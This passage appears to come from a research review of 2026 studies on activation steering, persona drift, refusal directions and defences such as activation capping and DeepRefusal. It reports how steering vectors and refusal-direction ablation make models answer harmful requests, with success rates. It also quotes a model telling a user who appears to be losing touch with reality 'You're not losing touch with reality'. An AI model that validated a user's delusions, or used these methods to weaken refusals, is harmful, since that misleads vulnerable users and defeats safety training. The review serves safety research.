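The other reason is that fine-tuning damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose before any steering was applied. The experiment compares the fine-tuned models only with the originals, so it cannot show whether learning to detect steering made the fine-tuned models easier to steer or whether any fine-tuning of this kind would have had the same effect. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned equally heavily on an unrelated task.

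Shrinking the fine-tuning changes can undo some of the damage without losing detection. When the researchers scaled the changes in Gemma to 90% of their size, the model still detected all the injections in the test, and its maths score recovered to 33.2%. At half size, the maths score was 78.1%, but detection fell to 43%. Testing these versions for resistance would show whether susceptibility falls along with the damage.

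The resistance tests also never asked the models to check for steering before answering. They show that training a model to detect steering does not automatically protect it. A model might still be able to use this ability if told to check for steering and try again, much as an instruction to get back on track made Llama-3.3-70B start over more often.

### Detection without training

Some models can detect steering without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's commercial Claude models, whose internals are not public. Lindsey told each model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. None of the nine models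 reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because a model that has already used the word could infer the injection from its own text. This rule excludes one answer that closely resembles ESR. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything and began to describe its normal state, but used the word "amphitheaters" in the description. It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported the injection. McKenzie and colleagues' test with off-topic openings showed that a model can correct itself like this from the text alone.

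Strong injections could also disrupt how the model described itself. When injected with the concept "vegetables", the model said in one answer that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it ate them.

The ability to tell steered from unsteered trials seems to come from post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect steering in about 40% of both steered and unsteered trials. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation. At the same stage, this model also began to predict that a user's coin flip would favour the harmless task.

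Detection in Gemma also depended on the role the model was playing, and it worked best in the ordinary chat format. When the prompt presented the test as a story or as a dialogue between two named characters, the model reported injections that had not happened. Steering that pushes a model out of its assistant persona may therefore make it worse at reporting the steering, although the experiment changed the persona only through prompts.

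The assistant's training also seems to suppress reports of steering. When the researchers ablated Gemma's refusal direction, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that refusal training also taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a denial from a model that has not been trained to detect steering is weak evidence that it has not registered the steering.

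*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar signal in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in unsteered trials, but later layers suppressed the difference. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with injections that ended before the model wrote anything, so the model could not have detected them by reading its own steered text. According to Rivera and Africa, the paper also found detection signals that the final layers suppress.

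It is less clear what the models are detecting. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7% at the best layers, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that the models register that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. Steering also produced plainly false reports. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

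Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may be reacting to anything out of the ordinary. They added trials with no steering, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Offering "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer did not help them distinguish the two. These models' reports are therefore weak evidence that they monitor their own activations rather than just noticing that something is odd.

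This distinction may matter less for recovery than for introspection, because a model could correct a bad answer without knowing whether a vector or a prompt had caused it. But these studies measured what models reported about an injection, not whether their answers to other questions improved once they noticed it. Rivera and Africa's results are a reason not to assume that they would.

### Returning through conversation

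A displaced assistant persona can also return because of what the user says next. The clearest example is Lu and colleagues' conversation with Qwen 3 32B as an insider-trading broker. After ordinary requests for explanations, the model refused in half of the reruns to help with a fake passport.

Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis changed with the questions it was asked while playing a broker. Qwen moved further from the assistant when the user asked about the broker's background, which required inventing a life story. It moved back, without being told to drop the role, when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments.

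Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". An attractor in the strict sense would draw the model back after a push without further help, which this conversation does not show. The user's questions were responsible for much of the return, and in other conversations too the model's position depended mainly on the latest message. This is also a single case study. In half of the reruns the model did not refuse, even with activations back in the normal range, so a return along the axis does not guarantee that the model will refuse again.

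The return is still relevant to persistence because it shows ordinary requests can bring back some of the assistant's behaviour even while the instruction to be someone else remains in the conversation. In this respect it goes further than ESR, in which Llama-3.3-70B returned to a question about probability or housekeeping and its identity was not challenged.

But Qwen had an easier task than a steered model, because only text kept it in the role, and each new question and answer added text that suited the assistant better. A steering vector does not fade as the conversation continues, because the experimenter adds it again at every token. To test whether conversation can overcome steering, researchers could steer a model away from the assistant, ask it a series of how-to questions, and then check whether it calls itself an AI and refuses harmful requests. Turning the steering off partway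 through some of the conversations would separate the effect of the vector from that of the text already written under it.

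## Side effects and limits of steering vectors

A steering experiment tests a trait's persistence only if the vector changes the trait it is named for. If a vector for an unrelated trait also weakens refusal, researchers may wrongly conclude that refusal depends on that trait. If strong steering garbles the text, a trait may seem to vanish even though nothing has replaced it. Several studies from 2026 measured side effects like these in open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the vectors they tested had effects beyond the named trait, and some did not have the named effect at all.

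### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal, including openness, hallucination, sycophancy and self-awareness, still affect it. They made each vector from multiple-choice questions by comparing activations at the answer that showed the trait with those at the answer that did not. They then steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 towards and away from each trait while the models answered harmful requests, presented either alone or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates.

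Some of the side effects were very large. Steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. In one example, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80%. The average change, ignoring its sign, was much smaller:

| Model | Request alone | First jailbreak template | Second jailbreak template |
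|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive. The table supports this for Qwen2.5 under jailbreaks, though sensitivity doesn't rise with every step up in model size. It shows no such trend for harmful requests alone.

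The effect of steering on safety was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful answers, as one might expect from a more compliant model. But steering towards coordination with AI reduced them, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

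The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted harmful answers much better. In every model except Qwen2.5-3B, vectors that pointed against refusal increased harmful answers, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under one of the jailbreaks. These correlations are very strong, but the reported statistics imply that they are based on only about nine vectors per model.

Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the side effects by removing it from each steering vector with directional ablation before adding the vector to the model. This reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. The overlap predicts the side effect well but accounts for only a small part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal involves other directions too, or that later layers transform what remains of the vector into something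 that suppresses refusal.

Li and colleagues found a similar geometric side effect in *Persona Non Grata*. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a conscientious and agreeable persona made it less safe, while prompting for the same persona did not. Overly strong steering is unlikely to explain this, because the mismatch between prompted and steered personas was clearest at the weakest steering they tested. Steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, towards the same persona also made it dangerous.

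Steering can also change the assistant's identity as a side effect. Lu and colleagues compared vectors for 240 traits with the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from it. Steering this model to be more dramatic therefore moves it away from its default character, even if the experimenter only wanted livelier prose.

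### Misalignment from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can produce a similar effect without changing the weights.

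They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the same coding requests through the original and fine-tuned versions. The average difference in activations gave them a steering vector, which they added to the original model. They counted answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent. These are the results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests:

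| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models on a second benchmark, HEx-PHI. The steered models stayed closer to the question than the fine-tuned models, which more often added unrequested programming content because they had been trained on insecure code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B.

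Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning the vector comes from. However, they added the vector at several times its natural size, so they compared ordinary fine-tuning with an enlarged version of one of its effects. The result also depended on where they added the vector, with the rate ranging from 0.3% to 34% across four nearby sets of layers in Qwen3.5-27B.

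A control vector, made in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code, produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, so the insecure-code result was not just the effect of adding any vector of this kind. Yet the secure-code model itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, half the rate after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning even on harmless code thus seems to weaken refusal in a way that the secure-code vector did not reproduce.

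The steering study measured "misalignment" only as compliance with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues, whose work on fine-tuning introduced the term, distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak because a fine-tuned model may still refuse direct harmful requests while expressing harmful views when asked open-ended questions. The steering study is therefore good evidence that a vector from a narrow task can weaken refusal across many kinds of harm, but weak evidence that the vector gives the model a malicious character.

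### One vector for two ethical theories

If steering could install a particular set of values, vectors for rival ethical theories should have different effects. Xu and Sun tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026). They chose Kantian ethics, in which an act is right or wrong because of the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which only the act's effects on welfare count.

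The researchers took the difference between a model's activations when instructed to apply a theory and when asked simply for a decision with reasons. They then steered the model while it answered new moral dilemmas. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each theory, whichever vector had produced it. This let them compare the Kantian vector with the utilitarian vector instead of only with no steering:

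specificity of the Kantian vector = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.30 to 0.50, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score to 0.49. The Kantian vector's gain over the unsteered model is 0.20, but its specificity, the difference between the two steered scores, is 0.01. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from something the two vectors have in common. Comparing the Kantian vector with a random vector would not reveal this, because a random vector lacks the common part.

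Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, equal to half a point on the judge's six-point rubric, and averaged the result over both theories. They made the vectors in three ways and tested each at two strengths. In all three models, every combination fell below the threshold, and the statistical test was precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. Prompting worked far better, since instructing the model to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a combined difference of 0.75 to 1 point.

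At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of answers were identical word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical pairs differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed it in exactly the same way. This evidence does not depend on a judge's scores, which is useful because the two judges agreed only weakly on Kantian scores.

The geometry of the vectors explains why they were interchangeable. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a part d that distinguishes them:

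v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If two steering vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the part that distinguishes them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun found that this part made up only 5–8%, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as an instruction to apply an ethical theory without naming one. The vectors therefore mostly encoded a general instruction to apply ethical theory, with little information about which one.

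Steering could separate other pairs of targets, such as an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The vectors for these tones shared less of their direction, and at twice their natural size they passed the same test in every model. Used alone at its natural size, the part that distinguishes the ethical vectors from each other produced about a tenth of the difference that prompting did. At higher strengths, it produced a quarter to four tenths of that difference before the quality of the answers fell too far.

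The instruction seems to affect the model through more than one position in the text. When the researchers replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompted run, the model's next-word probabilities matched those of the prompted run. But the rest of the answer recovered at most a tenth of the difference between the theories. The model presumably keeps drawing on the instruction's tokens as it generates later words, and a vector added elsewhere does not supply those tokens.

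These results weaken claims that steering has given a model particular values. A model steered with a "utilitarian" vector may produce more explicit moral reasoning without becoming more utilitarian. Its failure to become more utilitarian is also weak evidence that its original values withstand steering, because the vector contained so little that was specifically utilitarian.

The study covered only three small models and scored the reasons they gave, not the actions they recommended. Its results are compatible with the finding that value vectors partly follow Schwartz's circle. The researchers who compared those vectors first subtracted the average vector for all values, which removes much of what the vectors share. Without that subtraction, the vectors might still raise many values at once.

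### Sceptics and judges against sycophancy

Vectors with different names can have similar effects even when they point in different directions. In May 2026, Kelkar and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy using vectors that Lu and colleagues had made for roles such as sceptic, judge and devil's advocate. Each vector points from the default assistant to the role and was made without examples of sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues compared these vectors with a targeted one they made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

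The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The researchers measured how much more likely the model was to choose the answer that agreed with the user:

sycophancy = log P(agreeing answer) − log P(other answer)

On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 98% as much as the targeted vector in Qwen 3 32B and 68% as much in Gemma 2 27B. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17, so steering along several different directions can evidently reduce sycophancy in these models.

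The 98% figure for Qwen 3 32B is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model is sensitive to almost any steering vector of this size. The reported averages imply that random vectors produced about a third to almost half of the reduction that the role vectors did. Qwen 2.5 7B's disclaimers were similarly sensitive to a random vector. Random vectors had little effect on Gemma 2 27B, so its lower figure of 68% is better evidence that these roles matter.

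With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims that the researchers tested, so the role vectors did not simply make the model disagree with everything. However, 16 is a small sample, and an AI model graded the answers. Steering a model away from the assistant persona does not seem to be enough to reduce sycophancy. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator also lead away from that persona, but in Gemma they had little effect on sycophancy in either direction.

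The name of a role was only a rough guide to the effect of its vector. The scientist and contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, but this required steering Gemma towards these roles and Qwen away from them. A drop in sycophancy after steering with the scientist vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more like a scientist.

### A small part that works against the rest

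A vector can also contain a part that opposes its intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which standard steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Azizi and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal.

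Researchers measured how abruptly the model's first word changes when the steering vector changes slightly. They used the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to the vector, of the error in predicting a desired first word. This matrix identifies "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change can have a large effect that varies from one input to the next.

The sharpest 15 directions contained only about 1–5% of each vector's squared length. Steering along this part alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on most inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The share of inputs pushed the wrong way ranged from 53% to 100%, and it was 100% at all three layers for vectors meant to strengthen refusal in Llama.

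Removing the sharp part hardly changes a vector. If it makes up a share ε of the squared length, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is

√(1 − ε)

which is 0.975 for ε = 0.05. Yet the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 tests of longer answers. Steering with the sharp part alone exaggerates its normal influence, since it is usually a small part of the vector, but the improvement after removing it shows that it matters.

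Cosine similarity alone cannot establish whether two vectors control the same trait. Two vectors can have a cosine similarity close to 1 and still differ in their effects, and role vectors nearly at right angles to a targeted vector can reduce the same behaviour.

### Vectors that change meaning under another persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ when a prompt gives the model another persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered behaviour and how well they worked as probes.

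Persistence experiments deliberately move a model away from its default assistant persona and then look for what remains. If a probe trained on that persona stops detecting a preference after the shift, the preference may be gone, or the model may now represent it in a way the probe cannot read. Extracting a new vector under the new persona would help distinguish the two.

The problem is worse for some vectors than for others. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector steered the choices of every persona they tested in Gemma-3-27B. In open-ended answers, however, it made the evil persona's responses more evil but not the assistant's. A vector can therefore have the same effect across personas in one kind of test and different effects in another.

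### Text that breaks before the character settles

Stronger steering can make a model's text incoherent instead of making the new character more complete. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". As steering strength increased, text became incoherent sooner and more abruptly when they steered towards an unusual trait than when they steered back towards neutral behaviour. Experimenters who want coherent text therefore can't steer as strongly when replacing the assistant with an unusual character as when suppressing such a character.

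Like the knowledge test MMLU, other common measures failed to detect the early stages of this collapse. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly, and perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track coherence.

Cao and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-27B show how a collapse in coherence can be mistaken for a recovery of safety. As they increased the strength of the insecure-code vector, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.3% to 37.4%, then fell to 12.8% and finally to zero. The share fell because the model mostly stopped producing coherent answers, not because it started refusing again. When the share was 12.8%, only 63 of 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. When it reached zero, only four answers were coherent.

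Moderate steering can produce a believable character. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, moderately steered Qwen 3 32B gave itself a human name and career, while the strongest steering tended to produce mystical prose. The believable answers are limited evidence of a stable character, because the researchers asked their identity questions separately. A test of stability would ask the steered model about its past several times in one conversation and check whether it described the same person each time.

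### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suggest that text breaks down because the residual stream carries information about many things besides the trait, and steering it amplifies unrelated noise. Their remedy is to steer closer to where the trait enters the stream. For each attention head in a layer, they took the part that the head contributes to the persona vector and measured how well it matched the whole:

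score of a head = (contribution of the head) · (persona vector of the whole attention layer)

In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads of one layer scored highly for all six traits. When the researchers switched off these heads in Qwen, prompts that normally brought out a trait had less effect, while coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. Switching off random heads did not weaken the prompts' effect.

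They then compared steering the three heads with steering the residual stream and other parts of the network. They scored each method by the average trait level it could reach while keeping coherence above 80 out of 100. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For example, steering the heads to make Qwen humorous scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer.

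The remedy worked less well for harmful traits. All three exceptions in Llama involved amplifying "evil", sycophancy or hallucination. The researchers suggest that harmful behaviour involves more than style and depends on a wider set of circuits. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heads of this kind appeared in several layers, which would make them harder to isolate.

Steering only a few heads also does not ensure that a vector represents what it is meant to, since the vector still comes from the same kind of contrast between two sets of answers. These heads mainly control style, so steering them may keep text coherent partly because it changes less of the model's character. Izawa and colleagues did not test whether steering these heads changes how the model describes itself as an AI or when it refuses requests.

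### What a null result and a positive result can show

A null result is useful only if the experiment could have detected a change. In Cao and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B steered with the secure-code vector gave no harmful answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, and all 313 answers were coherent. The true rate of harmful answers under the same conditions is therefore unlikely to be above about 1%. The insecure-code vector at its strongest also gave a rate of zero, but only four answers were coherent, so this result is almost no evidence of whether the model would refuse.

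The secure-code result is also informative because a vector made the same way from insecure code did increase harmful answers, which shows the method could produce the effect. To claim that a model's identity survived steering, an experimenter should likewise show that the vector can change identity in some setting, that the answers remain coherent, and that the results rule out a change large enough to matter.

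Failing to find a usable vector is even weaker evidence that a trait resists steering, because another way of obtaining one may work. Zeng and colleagues, for example, took a working "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b. The refusals that remained under that vector appeared in the model's written reasoning, so a test of final answers alone could miss them. Zeng and colleagues also cite a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that more than one vector can fit the same evidence, so if one vector fails to move a trait, another might succeed.

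Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs, two traits that the model did not normally show suppressed each other, but this never happened when a pair included one of its default traits. The defaults may be robust, but they may also have seemed stable because each test added the vectors for both traits, which reinforced the default while pushing the model towards another trait.

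A positive result, in which a trait weakens or disappears while the text stays coherent, shows that the trait can be displaced under those conditions. It does not show that the trait depended on the quality the vector is named after. For example, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness made it answer more harmful requests. This shows that refusal in that model is easy to disturb, but does not establish that refusal depends on the model's representation of itself.

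To test whether the AI identity and refusal are connected, researchers could make vectors for two different self-descriptions in the same way, as Xu and Sun did for ethical theories, remove as much of their overlap with refusal as possible, and compare their effects. If only the vector that replaces the AI identity weakened refusal, and restoring the identity brought refusal back, that would be good evidence of a connection. If both vectors weakened refusal equally, the cause would more likely be something they share.

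## Holding the trained character in place

A chat model can leave its assistant character during an ordinary conversation, even without steering. Developers can counter this by keeping the model's activations within a set range while it runs, or by training it so that the behaviour they want is harder to displace. Researchers have tried both on open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Both help, but neither corrects a character whose values were wrong to begin with.

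### Drift without steering

Lu and colleagues studied persona drift by having other AI models play the user in long conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to therapy, and philosophical questions about AI. Three models played the user, in case one had habits that affected the results, and a person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

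In coding and writing conversations, the models moved only slightly along the Assistant Axis and stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much further from the assistant. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the next answer will fall on the axis. They turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers representing meaning, and fitted a linear regression. The regression explained 53–77% of the variation (R²) in the answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

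The 10% figure adds little support for this, because a change in position depends on the last two messages and the prediction used only one of them. If a user writes about grief for ten turns, the position will hardly change from one answer to the next, even if each message fully determines the position. The higher figures may also partly reflect the mix of subjects, since knowing whether a message is about code or grief would already predict the position fairly well.

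"Drift" may overstate how much models keep moving away from the assistant persona on their own. Much of the movement probably comes from models responding to each message as users become more personal or more philosophical. Models stayed near the assistant persona when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. They moved away when users made emotional disclosures, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to describe inner experience, such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

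One experiment suggests that a model also reconstructs its current character partly from what it computed during earlier answers. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had begun to describe itself as conscious. They then moved the stored activations from its past answers towards the assistant persona and left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 other questions, a judge's rating of how strongly the conscious persona came through fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9 with the edit. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and it used a single conversation.

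Coding may not always keep a model close to its assistant character. *ContextEcho* (2026) studies persona drift in long sessions in which models work as coding agents. It tests a remedy of about 78 tokens, consisting of a reminder that the model is an AI assistant and an example of the required format. On four new tasks with strict formatting rules, the remedy raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo with the same structure but no mention of a persona did at least as well, so these tasks provide no evidence that the remedy affected the character.

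All of Lu and colleagues' users were simulated, and the researchers say that a study with human users would help to confirm the trend.

### A floor under the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is activation capping, which sets a floor on how far a model's activations can move away from the assistant. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, the edit at each layer is

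h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of h along the axis. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and the floor is 5. The amount along the axis is 2, and min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the edit adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4), which has exactly 5 along the axis. At a token where h = (5, 5), the amount is already 7. Then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, and nothing changes. Ordinary steering with a coefficient of 3 would have had the same effect on the first token but would have pushed the second from 7 to 10.

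To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured positions on the axis across 912,000 responses from default assistants and role-played characters. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They note that the average assistant response is also at about this point. Many ordinary answers must therefore fall somewhat below the floor, so capping also affects models that have not drifted.

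Capping a single layer had little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, in the later part of each network. These settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on the 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful persona. Scores held up on tests of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school maths (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench).

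These prompts usually drew harmful answers without capping, so after a 60% cut roughly a quarter to a third would still do so. The true benefit may also be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the settings using the same prompts and tests they reported. None of the four tests measures creative writing, where capping seems most likely to reduce quality, since requests for a particular voice move a model away from the assistant character.

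Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with capping on. In one, a user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI sentience with Qwen's help. Qwen was cautious at first, but after the user mentioned that their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay used the user's messages word for word, so it shows how capping changes Qwen's answers but not how the user would have responded to them.

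Capping activations only on the tokens the model writes may be enough. When Beckmann and Butlin did this in Qwen 3 32B, the model's answers stayed close to the assistant persona, while its activations on the user's messages were almost the same as without capping. They suggest that during the user's turn the axis represents the user instead of the model's own persona. If so, capping every token, as Lu and colleagues did, could also distort how the model represents the user.

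### When the assistant itself is the problem

Capping keeps a model close to its usual assistant character, so it also preserves any faults from post-training, such as a tendency to flatter users or subtly bad values. Lu and colleagues therefore treat building a good character and stabilising it as separate tasks.

Safety training can also fail even when the model moves little from the assistant character. Zhong and Li's "compliant persona" vector and Gilg and colleagues' preference vector both weakened refusal without clearly replacing the assistant, so a floor on activations along the Assistant Axis is unlikely to catch either case reliably.

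*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training never defines the assistant character coherently. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. If so, capping would also preserve those patterns.

Anthropic also describes using the axis for monitoring, to detect when a model begins to drift towards another character. A developer could then review the conversation instead of automatically correcting every answer. Monitoring and capping both depend on the person running the model. Capping leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it off, and protection that stays with the model has to come from training.

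### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a training method that aims to keep a model refusing even when its refusal direction is removed. The method ablates the direction during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway.

They first compute the refusal direction r from the original model, in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues. During fine-tuning, they make a random choice at each layer l and another at each token t within it:

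h ← h − Q_l · M_{l,t} · (h·r)r

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the direction is ablated only when both are 1. At the best setting, p = 0.5, this happens a quarter of the time. The model cannot predict where the direction will be missing, so it has to learn to refuse without relying on it at any particular layer or token. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to break off and refuse. Harmless conversations in the training data help preserve its other abilities.

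Xie and colleagues tested the trained models in two ways, ablating either the original model's refusal direction or a new one computed from the trained model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the attack got the model to answer:

| Model | Before training, direction ablated | After training, old direction ablated | After training, new direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
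| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

In Llama 2, the defence was perfect against the old direction, but in the second test the new direction still removed a good part of the model's refusals. The training therefore seems to have partly moved refusal to another direction instead of making it independent of any single direction. In Llama 3, the defence also held against three other ways of constructing the direction.

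Protection against ablation did not always extend to other attacks. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded 86.5% of the time on the original Mistral 7B and 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal training. It almost never worked on the other three trained models.

Training with ablation left Llama 3 8B's general knowledge almost unchanged and lowered its maths score from 75.4% to 72.4%, but its rating for conversational quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. More frequent ablation during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It refused 20% with no ablation, 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% when the direction was always ablated.

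Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, independently tested DeepRefusal as a rival to their own method. Their results for Llama 3 8B were much worse than the original ones. The trained model answered 16% of harmful requests when they ablated a difference-of-means direction, and 37.5% when they ablated one found by optimisation. For Llama 2 7B their results were much better than the original ones, at 1% and 2.5%. Because the two papers disagree in both directions, no single percentage reliably measures how well DeepRefusal works. The result probably depends on the test prompts, the judge and how the tester finds the direction. Coalson and Hong also tested the models on 50 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts. After DeepRefusal, the share answered fell from 98% to 70% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 34% in Gemma 2 2B.

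Their own method repeats the process for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without any of them. When they ablated all ten directions at once, only 1% of attacks on the resulting Llama 3 8B succeeded. But ablating one further direction, which they found by optimisation and had not used in training, produced harmful answers to 17% of requests.

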